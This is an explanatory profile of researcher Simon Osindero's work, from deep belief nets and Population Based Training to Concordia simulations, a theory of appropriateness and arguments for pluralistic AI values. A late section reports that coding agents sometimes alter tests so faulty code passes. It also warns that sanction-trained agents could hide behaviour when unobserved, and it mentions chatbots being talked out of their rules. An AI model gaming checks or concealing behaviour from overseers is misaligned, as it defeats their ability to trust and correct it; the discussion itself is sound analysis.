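# Simon Osindero on multi-agent AI, appropriateness and virtual agent economies

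## Who is Simon Osindero, and what did he work on before multi-agent safety?

Simon Osindero is a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind. His best-known paper, written in 2006 with Geoffrey Hinton and Yee Whye Teh, introduced the deep belief net, one of the results that revived interest in neural networks with many layers. Since 2023, much of his work has been about AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal with limited supervision by taking actions such as using tools or making purchases. This work includes Concordia, a software library for simulating groups of agents, a theory of how people and AI systems judge what behaviour is appropriate in a situation, and proposals for markets in which agents trade. CSAuthors' bibliography, *Simon Osindero*, lists at least 67 papers between 2002 and 2025. All 35 publications in ML Anthology's *Osindero, Simon* have co-authors, so an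 outsider can rarely tell which ideas in a paper are his.

### Career

Osindero described his early life and education in Kaptur's 2015 interview, *10 questions to an artificial intelligence architect*. He grew up in rural north-west England and studied natural sciences at Cambridge, earning a master's degree in experimental and theoretical physics. David MacKay's final-year course on information theory got him interested in machine learning. He also heard through MacKay about a four-year doctoral programme in neuroscience at University College London, which accepted him although he had no background in the subject. Time in Hinton's group there decided his research direction, and Hinton continued to supervise him from a distance after moving to Toronto. Peter Dayan, a theoretical neuroscientist, also advised him. For his doctorate, Osindero looked for links between how machines can learn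 without labelled examples and how the brain comes to represent what the eyes see.

He then joined Hinton in Toronto as a postdoctoral researcher, and the deep belief net dates from that period. Afterwards he left academia for Idilia, a Montreal start-up working on language software, and later co-founded LookFlow in San Francisco with a friend, Bobby Jaros. LookFlow built an interface for searching and exploring collections of pictures and other items. Yahoo bought the company at the end of 2013, and Osindero became "A.I. Architect" at Flickr, Yahoo's photo-sharing site.

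In the interview, he said his long-term research goals were to help the field towards human-level AI and to figure out how the brain works. He said he started LookFlow partly to gain enough freedom to pursue them. The interview does not cover safety. The research directions he called promising were technical ones, such as learning without labels, attention and memory.

He moved to Google DeepMind between that interview and June 2016, when *Strategic Attentive Writer for Learning Macro-Actions* (Vezhnevets, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) listed it as his affiliation. The Org's *Simon Osindero*, an undated staff directory entry, gives his current title as Principal Research Scientist at Google and mentions a post as Director of Research at DeepMind. It also places him in Antarctica, so it deserves limited trust.

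### The deep belief net

A neural network is a set of simple computing units joined by connections, and it learns through small changes to the strengths of those connections, called weights. The units between input and output form its hidden layers. More hidden layers should let a network build complicated features out of simple ones, such as strokes out of pixels and digits out of strokes, but in the early 2000s researchers had trouble training networks with more than one or two. In *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006) approached this problem with a generative model, which learns what the data look like well enough to produce new examples. An ordinary classifier learns only to sort examples into classes.

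They started from a problem that statisticians call explaining away. Suppose a house jumps, either because of an earthquake or because a truck hit it. Both causes are rare, and they are independent. But once someone has seen the house jump, learning that there was an earthquake makes the truck much less likely, so the observation makes the two causes dependent. In a network with hundreds of hidden units per layer, there are so many of these dependencies that inferring which hidden causes produced a given image becomes intractable.

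The building block that avoids this is the restricted Boltzmann machine. It has one layer of visible units, which hold the data, and one layer of hidden units, with connections between the layers and none within them. Given an image, each hidden unit can switch on or off independently of the others. Training then changes the weight between visible unit *i* and hidden unit *j* according to a difference:

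$$\Delta w_{ij} \propto \langle v_i h_j \rangle_{\text{data}} - \langle v_i h_j \rangle_{\text{reconstruction}}$$

The data term measures how often the two units are on together while the network holds a real image. The reconstruction term measures the same thing after the network has passed the image up to the hidden units and back down. Strictly, these passes should continue until the statistics settle. Stopping after a few is a shortcut called contrastive divergence, which is much faster and works well in practice.

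Stacking these machines produces a deep network. The researcher trains one on the images, freezes its weights, and uses them to turn every image into a pattern of hidden activity. Those patterns are the training data for the next machine, and the process repeats for each further layer. The method is "greedy" because each layer learns without taking account of the layers above it. Hinton and colleagues proved that, with exact learning, adding a layer never lowers a lower bound on the probability that the model gives to the data. They used contrastive divergence instead of exact learning, and acknowledged that this voids the guarantee. A slower fine-tuning stage then adjusts all the layers to one another, alternating upward passes from real images with downward passes that generate images.

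They tested the network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. It had three hidden layers and about 1.7 million weights. Greedy training took a few hours per layer, and the whole process took about a week. The table gives error rates for the version of the task in which the learning method has no information about which pixels are adjacent. Backpropagation, the usual way to train a network, uses the errors at the output to work out how each weight should change.

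| Method | Test error |
|---|---|
| Deep belief net, greedy training only | 2.49% |
| Deep belief net, after fine-tuning | 1.25% |
| Support vector machine | 1.4% |
| Backpropagation, two hidden layers | 1.51% |
| Backpropagation, one hidden layer of 800 units | 1.53% |
| Nearest neighbour (best version) | 2.8% |

The network misread 15 fewer digits in 10,000 than the support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. Methods that did use the layout of the image were already well ahead. Hinton and colleagues listed a convolutional network, which scans for the same feature all over an image, with an error rate of 0.95%, and another that reached 0.4% by also training on artificially distorted images. I think the paper is important because it showed that a network with several hidden layers could learn something useful at every layer, not because of its accuracy.

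That demonstration helped to revive the field. Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. In his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines*, Hinton (2024) credited stacks of restricted Boltzmann machines with making deep learning work better between 2006 and 2011. For the stacking he cited another 2006 paper, written with Ruslan Salakhutdinov, so the deep belief net paper shares the credit. In the method he described, the stack supplies only the starting weights, and backpropagation with labelled examples then adjusts them. Starting from these weights makes training much faster and requires far fewer labels. Christian Igel, a computer scientist at the University of Copenhagen, told Physics Today, in *Leaders in artificial neural network development share 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*, that Hinton "basically revived the field under the name deep learning". In the Kaptur interview, Osindero credited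 the laboratories of Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio as well as his own paper.

Researchers later found other ways to choose starting weights and stopped using the stacks. Hinton compared the stacks to an enzyme, which helps a transition happen and is not needed afterward.

### Conditional GANs

At Flickr Osindero came back to generative models by another route. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, had just proposed training two networks against each other. A generator *G* turns random noise *z* into images, and a discriminator *D* estimates the probability that an image *x* came from the real data. Mirza and Osindero (2014), in *Conditional Generative Adversarial Nets*, gave both networks an extra piece of information *y*, such as the label of a digit, so that a user could ask for a "7" and get one. The objective is

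$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x|y)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z|y)))]$$

Training adjusts *D* to raise this quantity, by scoring real images near 1 and generated ones near 0, and adjusts *G* to lower it. The method also produced tags for Flickr photographs, with mixed success. For a picture whose tags included "raspberry" and "homemade", it offered "cream" and "cookie" but also "chicken". Mirza and Osindero called their results "extremely preliminary", and the conditional version scored 132 on their measure of fit to MNIST, well below the original's 225.

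### Population Based Training

Much of Osindero's early work at DeepMind concerned the training process itself. Anyone who trains a neural network has to choose settings that the training does not learn, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. These settings are called hyperparameters, and a bad choice can ruin a run that takes weeks. One can try many settings in parallel and throw most of the results away, or try them one after another and wait. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, with Osindero as third author, combined the two approaches in a single round of training:

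1. A population of models starts training in parallel, each with its own random weights and settings.
2. Every so often, each model gets a score on the measure that the researchers actually care about, which can differ from the one that training optimises directly.
3. In one version of the method, a model in the bottom 20% copies the weights and settings of a model picked at random from the top 20%.
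4. The copy's settings then change slightly, each multiplied by 1.2 or 0.8 at random.
5. Training resumes from there, and the cycle repeats until the end of the run.

No central controller has to keep the models in step. Each needs access only to the others' scores, weights and settings.

The clearest gain came on 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional game environments. With a population of 40, the best model averaged 106% of human performance across the levels, compared with 93% when 40 models trained with random settings and no copying. Some other gains were small, such as on StarCraft II mini-games, where the average rose from 36% to 39%.

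Jaderberg and colleagues also tested which parts of the method improved results. Copying weights alone helped somewhat, but the best results required changing the settings as well. Finding one good combination of settings was not enough, since models that used the final combination from the start did worse than models whose settings changed during training. The method's weakness is that copying reduces variety, which in a population of ten or fewer could leave every model stuck on the same mediocre solution.

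### Promptbreeder

Six years later, *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), a paper with Osindero among its five authors, applied the same cycle of variation and selection to the prompts given to language models. A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text, and a prompt is the text it starts from. Small changes in a prompt can change the quality of the answer considerably, and in 2023 people mostly wrote prompts by hand. Promptbreeder used a language model to rewrite them instead. Fernando and colleagues noted the similarity to Population Based Training, and Chrisantha Fernando co-wrote both papers.

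Promptbreeder keeps a population of 50 units. Each unit holds two task-prompts, which are instructions for solving a problem, and one mutation-prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting task-prompts. (One of the mutation-prompts ends with the words "there's a good chap".) The algorithm picks two units and scores them on questions from the training set. It then overwrites the loser with an altered copy of the winner, and over 20 to 30 generations the prompts adapt to the subject. The language model makes the alterations:

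$$P' = \text{LLM}(M + P) \qquad M' = \text{LLM}(H + M)$$

Here *P* is a task-prompt, *M* is a mutation-prompt, and the plus sign joins two pieces of text. *H* is a fixed instruction to summarise and improve whatever follows it. The equation for *P′* produces a new instruction for solving problems, and the equation for *M′* produces a new one for rewriting instructions. Fernando and colleagues call the system self-referential because it changes its own way of making changes. The full algorithm chooses at random among nine kinds of alteration, one of which works backwards from a correct solution to an instruction that might have led to it.

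Google's PaLM 2-L model scored 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with Promptbreeder's best evolved prompt, the single word "SOLUTION". OPRO, a rival automatic method, had reached 80.2% with the instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step.

It is less clear than the headline suggests how much of this came from the self-reference. Removing any of the self-referential parts hurt performance in nearly all cases, but the largest benefit came from rewriting the task-prompts before any evolution had taken place. Fernando and colleagues also noted that evolution changes the wording of the prompts but not the procedure for using them, so the system falls well short of what they called the open-endedness of human thought.

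### Open-endedness and safety

Open-endedness is a system's capacity to keep producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. This definition comes from Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper of which Osindero is not an author. Novelty means that an observer who stops learning at some point finds the system's later output harder and harder to predict. Learnability means that an observer who has seen more of the output predicts the rest better than one who has seen less. A stream of random digits isn't open-ended because seeing more of it doesn't improve prediction, and a clock isn't because it soon becomes predictable. Hughes and colleagues argued that any superhuman AI would need open-endedness, and that the ingredients for it were already available.

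Apart from Promptbreeder, Osindero's technical work closest to this topic is Genie (2024), a model that generates interactive environments where an agent can act and see the results. ML Anthology lists 25 authors for it, including Edward Hughes. According to the abstract of *Open-Endedness, World Models, and the Automation of Innovation*, a 2025 ICLR talk by another researcher, the motive for such models is that a wide variety of generated environments can train more general and robust agents than a fixed set can.

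This definition leads almost directly to a safety problem. Alignment means making an AI system behave as its developers, its users or people at large want, and developers check for it largely by testing the system before release. A tester is an observer whose knowledge stops on the day of the test, so their predictions about an open-ended system get worse the longer it runs. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues argued in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025) that such systems make alignment, predictability and control harder to maintain. *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026) extends the argument to agents that keep changing themselves, and adds the risk that they become misaligned as they change.

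Promptbreeder is a mild example. Few people would have guessed that "SOLUTION" would beat a careful instruction, but the surprise did no harm because the system could change only prompts and the maths problems had known answers. No such answers exist for an agent that deals with strangers or spends money. Learnability helps somewhat, because an observer who keeps watching can keep catching up. This is a reason to monitor open-ended systems while they run, as well as test them beforehand. But monitoring can detect a harmful novelty only after the system has produced it.

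## How do people and AI systems work out what is appropriate?

There is no set of correct answers for testing how an agent deals with strangers, but researchers can watch it deal with simulated strangers before it meets real ones. *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Concordia library for this purpose. Osindero is one of the paper's ten authors.

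Social scientists have used agent-based models for decades. In these simulations, many programmed individuals follow simple rules while the researcher observes what the group does. In Concordia, a language model generates each individual's behaviour, so the individuals can talk to one another, make plans and draw on common sense. One early example simulated a small-town election in which several agents ran for mayor and another ran a smear campaign against a candidate.

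### One turn of a simulation

Suppose that an agent called Alice has walked into a bakery. A turn goes like this:

1. Alice receives an observation in plain English, such as the price of a loaf. The program adds it to her long-term memory, which is a store of sentences.
2. Her components update. Each component covers one aspect of her, such as her plans or her finances. It retrieves the relevant memories, because her whole history would not fit into a prompt, and the language model summarises them. A component can also be ordinary code, such as one that tracks hunger by counting calories.
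3. The program joins the summaries into a prompt that asks what Alice does next, and the language model replies with an action in words: "Alice buys a loaf".
4. So far this is only an attempt. The game master, a special agent that runs the simulated world, determines what actually happens.
5. The game master sends an observation to every agent who would have noticed the event, and the next turn begins.

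The name comes from tabletop games such as Dungeons & Dragons, where one player narrates the story and referees it. Concordia's game master has a memory and components of its own, which describe the state of the world. It produces an event $e_t$ from the attempted action $a_t$:

$$e_t \sim p(\cdot \mid f^e(\mathbf{z}_t), a_t)$$

Here $\mathbf{z}_t$ is the game master's set of summaries at time *t*, $f^e$ arranges them into a prompt, and *p* is the language model. The symbol ~ means that the model samples a likely continuation, so the same attempt can turn out differently in another run. The experimenter can make important quantities, such as money or votes, "grounded variables", which the game master tracks explicitly rather than leaving them to the generated story. If Alice has two dollars and the loaf costs three, the game master can tell her that the purchase failed.

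Users choose the components. One set comes from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who held that people generally act as though they were answering three questions:

1. What sort of situation am I in?
2. What sort of person am I?
3. What would someone like me do here?

An agent built this way looks for the appropriate action rather than calculating which action would benefit it most. Vezhnevets and colleagues hypothesised that language models can answer these questions fairly realistically because they have absorbed so much human culture.

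Two years later, *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025), which Osindero also co-authored, described how the library had changed. The game master is now built from interchangeable components, like the players. An "entity" is a named container for components, so it can also represent a company or a court. Any number of components can supply context, but exactly one chooses the entity's action. With this design, an engineer can write a new memory or planning component once, and a designer can build many scenarios from existing components without writing component code.

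The redesign matters because people want different things from a simulation. Borrowing from a theory of role-playing games, Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguished Evaluationists, who want a fair test of AI systems, from Dramatists, who want a good story, and Simulationists, who want a realistic model of the world. A game master configured for drama may let an unlikely plot twist succeed, which is fine for a game but would mislead anyone who read the result as a forecast.

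### The Concordia contest

The largest Evaluationist use so far is a contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025), which Osindero did not co-author, reports the results. The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents. Every agent ran on the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so the teams competed only on the code around it.

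The agents had to cooperate with partners whose interests only partly matched theirs. Friends had to agree on a pub, merchants haggled over fruit, workers decided whether to strike, and two villages negotiated an alliance against raiders. In a reality show, contestants played classic games of trust and betrayal. The final scenarios were new to the teams. In some, copies of the submitted agent formed the majority, while in others a single copy joined an existing group and had to learn its habits.

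The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best score theoretically possible. Only five agents clearly beat a simple "rational agent" baseline. Scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. Gemma 2 was a small model even in 2024, so these scores are weak evidence about the best agents of 2026. The pattern of weaknesses is more interesting, because a group of strangers needs two of the hard skills, following conventions and discouraging bad behaviour, to hold together.

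### Do simulated people resemble real ones?

The contest cannot answer this question because it measured cooperation and no humans took part. In 2023, Vezhnevets and colleagues called the question the field's highest priority. They thought the best evidence would come from predicting what people will do in a new situation, then comparing the prediction with what real people do. Weaker evidence includes agreement with an established theory, such as that demand falls when prices rise.

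They listed several reasons for doubt. A language model was trained on many papers about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so its choices in that game may reflect those papers. It may reproduce stereotypes of a group instead of the group's actual experience, especially for minorities. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can change its behaviour. A model that imitates voters well on one question may do badly on the next, so researchers have to check each use separately.

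Several contest participants told Smith and colleagues that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios than on the final ones, which may be a sign of overfitting. A simulation that researchers adjust until it reproduces known human results could fail in the same way on a new question. Without a direct comparison with human results on that question, a Concordia run is a reasonable way to find hypotheses or pilot an experiment, but a poor basis for policy.

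### A language model in the head

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, took the mechanism of a Concordia agent and proposed it as a model of human decisions. Osindero is the last of the fourteen authors. By appropriateness they mean a community's shared sense of what conduct or speech fits a given situation. People who disagree about fundamental values still have to live together, and on this theory appropriateness helps by preventing conflicts and settling those that arise. The theory sets out to explain five facts:

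| Fact | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context dependence | What is appropriate varies with situation, role and culture | You may mock your own father, but a friend who agrees too warmly gives offence |
| Arbitrariness | The community could have settled on something else | Religious dissenters accepted persecution over making the sign of the cross with two fingers or three |
| Automaticity | People usually act appropriately without thinking about it | Lowering one's voice indoors |
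| Dynamism | Standards can change quickly | Mask-wearing early in the COVID-19 pandemic |
| Sanctioning | Social approval and disapproval support the standard | Telling off an acquaintance for using a slur |

The formal model describes an "actor", a word that the Concordia team now prefers because "agent" is turning into the name of a product. When an observation $o_t$ arrives, the actor builds up a "global workspace", which is all the information available to it for the current decision. The workspace starts with the observation and grows one piece at a time. Each new piece $z_t^{(k)}$ comes either from inference or from recall:

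$$z_t^{(k)} \sim p(\cdot \mid \phi_k^Z(\mathbf{z}_t^{(k-1)})) \qquad \text{or} \qquad z_t^{(k)} = \underset{m \in M_t}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; S(m, \phi^Q(\mathbf{z}_t^{(k-1)}))$$

The left equation describes inference. $\mathbf{z}_t^{(k-1)}$ is the workspace so far, and $\phi_k^Z$ turns it into a question such as "What sort of person am I?" A prediction network *p*, which works like a language model, generates the answer. The right equation describes recall. $M_t$ is the set of stored memories, $\phi^Q$ turns the workspace into a search query, and *S* measures how similar each memory *m* is to that query. The actor retrieves the closest match.

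After *K* such pieces, the actor samples an action $a_t$ and stores the episode:

$$a_t \sim p(\cdot \mid \phi^{\pi}(\mathbf{z}_t^{(K)})) \qquad M_{t+1} = M_t \cup \{\phi^M(\mathbf{z}_t)\}$$

Here $\phi^{\pi}$ is the question of what the actor does next, given everything in the workspace. $\phi^M$ converts the finished workspace, including the action, into a form suitable for storage, and ∪ adds it to the existing memories.

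In what Leibo and colleagues call predictive pattern completion, an actor chooses what to do by generating a likely continuation of the situation so far. Suppose Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she recalls that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she probably eats the banana. If she recalls instead that eating apples is forbidden, the result is the same, but this memory will also influence her on many other occasions.

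The model differs from most theories of choice in economics and machine learning mainly in that nothing in it maximises a reward. Leibo and colleagues concede that reward-based theories can fit the same facts, and claim only that theirs is simpler. A reward theorist has to specify what people find rewarding before explaining anything else. In Leibo and colleagues' theory, tastes can come from experience. For example, someone who remembers many happy hours listening to Mongolian folk music concludes that they are the kind of person who likes it.

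That advantage is real, but the theory's claim to simplicity is weaker than it looks. It replaces the reward function with a network that has already absorbed a whole culture, which is a large assumption. As its proponents point out, a powerful enough network could also imitate a reward-maximiser perfectly, so behaviour alone can't show which theory is right. Concordia agents don't provide independent support either, because they were built to follow March and Olsen's questions.

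### From convention to norm

The theory explains social rules in three steps. A convention, following the philosopher Ruth Millikan, is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. Leibo and colleagues define sensitivity to convention by an imaginary edit to memory. Let *m* be a memory in which people respond to observation *o* with action *a*, and let *m′* be a copy in which they respond with *a′* instead. For a convention-sensitive actor,

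$$p(a \mid z(o,m')) < p(a \mid z(o,m)) \quad \text{and} \quad p(a \mid z(o,m')) < p(a' \mid z(o,m'))$$

where *z(o, m)* is the workspace that the actor builds from the observation and the memory. The edit makes the old action less likely than before, and less likely than the new one. If you replaced every "hello" in someone's memory with "duck duck duck", they would start greeting people that way.

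A sanction is an utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval. An actor is sensitive to sanctions if adding a sign of disapproval after an action in its memory makes it less likely to take that action. The disapproval can be aimed at someone else, as when the actor hears gossip about another person's punishment. Which acts count as disapproval is largely a matter of convention.

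A behaviour is a norm if a conventional pattern of sanctions that holds among strangers encourages it or discourages its opposite. Only the sanctioning has to be conventional, so people might have good practical reasons for the behaviour itself.

For example, a woman moves to a new city and starts commuting by train. On her second morning, a man takes a loud phone call and three passengers turn and stare at him. She recognises the stares as disapproval because people use them that way where she comes from. When her own phone rings the next day, she remembers the scene, which makes her more likely to let it ring or to whisper. A week later she stares at somebody else, so she is now sanctioning others herself and giving the next newcomer another precedent. This is a norm rather than a private custom, such as a family's habit of washing their hands on coming home, because the passengers don't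 know each other.

Suppose the carriage also has a sign saying "No phone calls". The sign states an explicit norm, one that people can put into words as a rule. How loudly two friends may talk is an implicit norm, because people recognise a violation but can't state the exact limit. In the model, an explicit norm works through memory and the workspace, while an implicit one is already part of the network *p*. With enough repetition, an explicit norm can become implicit, a process called consolidation, which accounts for automaticity. After a few months, the commuter silences her phone without remembering the stares.

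The example also shows why one person can't abolish a norm. If she started making calls, the other passengers would only stare, but if enough of them made calls too, the precedents would shift and the rest would follow. Leibo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a minority won over the whole group once it exceeded about 25% of its members.

Osindero and his colleagues conjecture that populations tend to keep their norms and that newcomers adopt them. The second conjecture assumes that newcomers recognise when they are being sanctioned. When the anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with Inuit hosts in northern Canada, she repeatedly missed their warnings about showing emotion in public, and they had to resort to harsher ones. An AI system could miss similar warnings from many more people.

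### What this means for AI systems

If appropriateness depends on context, a system that applies one standard to every occasion will satisfy few people. Leibo and colleagues argue that this is why chatbots so often sound like corporate helplines. A chatbot has little information about who is talking to it or why, so bland answers are safest.

Their remedy is specialisation. For example, a phone might have two apps, one for technical support and one for writing comedy, that run on the same language model. Either could do the other's job, but by choosing an app, the user tells the system which norms apply without revealing private information such as their age or race. A user who gets a crude joke from the comedy app has little to complain about, while the same joke from technical support would be inappropriate.

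On a larger scale they propose decentralised post-training, in which a company provides a general base model and is responsible for basic safety, ethical and legal safeguards. App developers and communities then adapt their own copies. They can add explicit norms through instructions in the prompt, or implicit norms by training the network further. Leibo, Osindero and others later turned these ideas into four design principles and rejected the idea that rational people would converge on one morality.

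The obvious drawback is that the base company gives up some control. Leibo and colleagues raise the case of an extremist network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust. They say there is no single answer to when the company should step in. They also hope users will leave badly run communities, which would put pressure on the rest to improve. That works only if leaving is easy, and they acknowledge that it may not be when a person's friends are all in the same community.

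Communities could also teach their systems through sanctions, as they teach newcomers. Because a "dislike" button would be crude, Leibo and colleagues suggest that systems learn from the tone of users' replies and from moderators' past decisions, including cases where people sanction one another. Users could manipulate this learning, as when users of Tay, a chatbot released in 2016, coordinated to train it to speak offensively. Leibo and colleagues therefore want systems to assess whether a user is a credible source, and to hold back a newly learned norm until it passes stress tests.

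AI systems can also sanction people. Chatbots already do this when they refuse a request or explain why a phrase is hurtful, and an artificial teacher would have to do it to keep order in class. There is a case for it outside the classroom too, since a companion chatbot that plays along with extremist jokes may teach its user that such jokes are normal. But a government could also order every chatbot to correct impolite citizens, which Leibo and colleagues find relatively dystopian. Who decides what AI systems sanction is therefore at least as important as whether they learn to sanction.

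### Can the theory say that a norm is bad?

Under the heading "pathological appropriateness", Leibo and colleagues admit that appropriate behaviour can be harmful. Slaveholding societies considered slavery appropriate. Politeness can suppress the conversations that would reveal how unpopular a dictator is. In workplaces, the expectation that somebody should volunteer for thankless tasks falls more heavily on women. The researchers respond that "appropriate" does not mean "morally good", and that there is no neutral standpoint from which to match the two.

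This is defensible in a descriptive theory, because a good account of how norms persist should cover the terrible ones. But it doesn't help anyone decide which norms to oppose. The theory does include a standard of sorts, "collective flourishing", which means cooperation, adaptation and innovation across a society. But precedent doesn't explain why flourishing matters, or whose flourishing counts when a norm benefits one group at another's expense.

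Their account of moral language makes the difficulty sharper. They write that calling something moral asserts that the community approves of it, and so encourages it. On that reading, an early abolitionist who called slavery immoral in a society that approved of it was saying something false. They could reply that the abolitionist was appealing to other norms of the same society, or trying to change what it approved of. Both replies plausibly describe how reform happens, but neither explains why the abolitionist was right. They leave open whether a few norms, such as minimising harm, might hold everywhere.

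This is a practical gap for AI design, because a system that learns norms from sanctions will learn unjust norms as efficiently as just ones. Under the proposal, the base model's safeguards would have to catch the unjust norms. The hardest moral decisions therefore fall to the companies and governments that set those safeguards, and the theory offers them little guidance beyond considering whether people will accept the decision as legitimate.

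### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Leibo and colleagues also based their case for thinking about appropriateness on how AI systems learn. They wrote that the most powerful systems of the time had all learned by imitating human language rather than by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Earlier safety researchers had worried that a cleaning robot maximising its reward for a tidy room might throw away a phone along with the sweet wrappers. A language model can already distinguish rubbish from a phone, so it can be instructed to behave like a human janitor. Leibo and colleagues expected its failures to look like an actor forgetting a part, as when a user talks a chatbot out of its rules, rather than like indifference to side effects.

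Reinforcement learning was already used in 2024, mostly to adjust a chatbot's manner based on human ratings. Since then, the leading laboratories have used far more of it, on tasks such as mathematics and programming where a computer can check the result. This training starts from a model that has already learned from human text, so the point about common sense still holds, and today's agents can recognise that a phone is not rubbish.

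The prediction about failures holds up less well. Coding agents sometimes cheat, for instance by changing a test so that faulty code passes. This is close to the older worry that a system will score well on a measure without achieving its purpose. An agent can know what a person would consider appropriate and still not act on it. The argument from simplicity also reverses for agents trained by reinforcement learning. A reward function is an extra assumption that a theorist has to defend when explaining human behaviour, but engineers wrote the reward function for these agents, and leaving it out of the explanation makes their behaviour harder to understand.

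This affects the proposal to learn from sanctions, because Leibo and colleagues suggest, as one method, converting signs of approval and disapproval into a reward for reinforcement learning. An agent trained that way could learn to avoid disapproval by hiding its behaviour instead of changing it. Checking users' credibility, the remedy for Tay, would not help, because the users' disapproval is sincere. Testers would also need to compare how the agent behaves when its community can see the result with how it behaves when nobody there can.

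## Why do he and his co-authors argue against planning for one AI with one set of values?

In two 2025 papers, Osindero and his co-authors argued against planning for a single AI. Both papers use the word "patchwork", but for different claims. In the first, they argued that people will go on disagreeing about right and wrong, so developers should let an AI system's norms differ between communities instead of trying to align it with one morality. An AI system can learn a community's norms only if developers allow this variation. In the second, they argued that AI as capable as people may first appear as a network of narrower agents. Neither claim implies the other, because one company could build a single, very capable system that adapts to every community it serves, and a network of a million agents could follow one moral code.

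### The case against one set of values

The claim about values comes from Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*. Five of the six authors work at Google DeepMind, but a disclaimer explains that the opinions are their own and do not represent the company or its safety researchers. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Much thinking about alignment assumes that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up agreeing on one ethics. This is the Axiom of Rational Convergence.
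2. The axiom is optional. A consistent approach to AI safety can do without it.
3. In practice, deep disagreements survive education, information and time to think.
4. Societies hold together anyway, because conventions, norms and institutions such as courts and parliaments keep most conflicts from turning violent.
5. AI systems that apply one moral standard everywhere would provoke resistance, lose people's trust and put those institutions under strain.

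They conclude that developers should ask how people who disagree can live together, instead of asking how to align AI with human values as though there were only one set of them.

The second step relies on a comparison with geometry. Euclid's system assumes that exactly one line through a given point runs parallel to a given straight line. Mathematicians found that replacing this axiom gives other, equally consistent geometries that describe curved surfaces such as a sphere. Leibo and colleagues suspect that the convergence axiom is independent of the rest of AI safety in the same way.

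The comparison shows that someone could reject the axiom without contradiction, but not that the axiom is false. A surveyor can find out which geometry fits the ground by measuring the angles of a large triangle, but nobody can run an equivalent test on the axiom, because it is about ideal conditions that no real debate has met. The long disagreement between Christians and Buddhists over whether people have souls is evidence against convergence, but a believer in the axiom can always reply that the discussion isn't over. The stronger argument is the practical one that developers have to release AI systems while people still disagree.

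The quilt in the title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to "sewing together a very large, elaborate, polychrome quilt" rather than to seeing a deep truth more clearly. Leibo and colleagues connect this to the blogger Scott Alexander's distinction between mistake theory and conflict theory. Mistake theorists think people disagree because somebody has made an error that better reasoning could correct, while conflict theorists think people often disagree because they want incompatible things. For example, when a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, both sides may fully understand the facts and each other. They need a court or some other procedure that both will tolerate.

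The same problem comes up with goals that sound universal. Almost everyone is against human extinction, but any concrete plan to prevent it must settle which sacrifices are acceptable today and who makes them. Leibo and colleagues expect such plans to face two familiar obstacles. Countries may hesitate to start because they fear that others won't join, and once a plan is running, each has a reason to enjoy the safety while leaving the sacrifices to others. Better moral philosophy would not remove either obstacle. I think this is the most persuasive part of the paper, because it applies even if the axiom is true.

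They propose four design principles:

| Principle | What it asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual grounding | The system knows what situation it is in | It can tell a quiet library from a casino |
| Community customisation | Communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by wider society | A religious school and a comedy club choose different rules about language |
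| Continual adaptation | The system keeps learning from approval and disapproval after its release | It notices that a neutral word has become an insult |
| Polycentric governance | Several overlapping authorities share the decisions | Users, app developers, platforms and regulators each control some of its behaviour |

Contextual grounding reduces privacy because the system holds sensitive data, such as where its user is and who they are with. Leibo and colleagues suggest remedies such as processing the data on the user's own device. Polycentric governance draws on the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources without one central authority. It is attractive because no single body's mistake sets the rules for everyone. But overlapping authorities will sometimes give conflicting orders, and the principle doesn't determine which order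 to follow.

### Is coherent extrapolated volition really the opposite view?

The paper's main example of the axiom is a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher. Yudkowsky (2004) introduced it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* with the example of a man called Fred who wants a diamond. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky called box B Fred's "volition", because Fred would choose it if he knew the facts. He suggested that a superintelligent AI should act on the volition of humanity as a whole, which he described as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster" and had grown into the people we would like to be.

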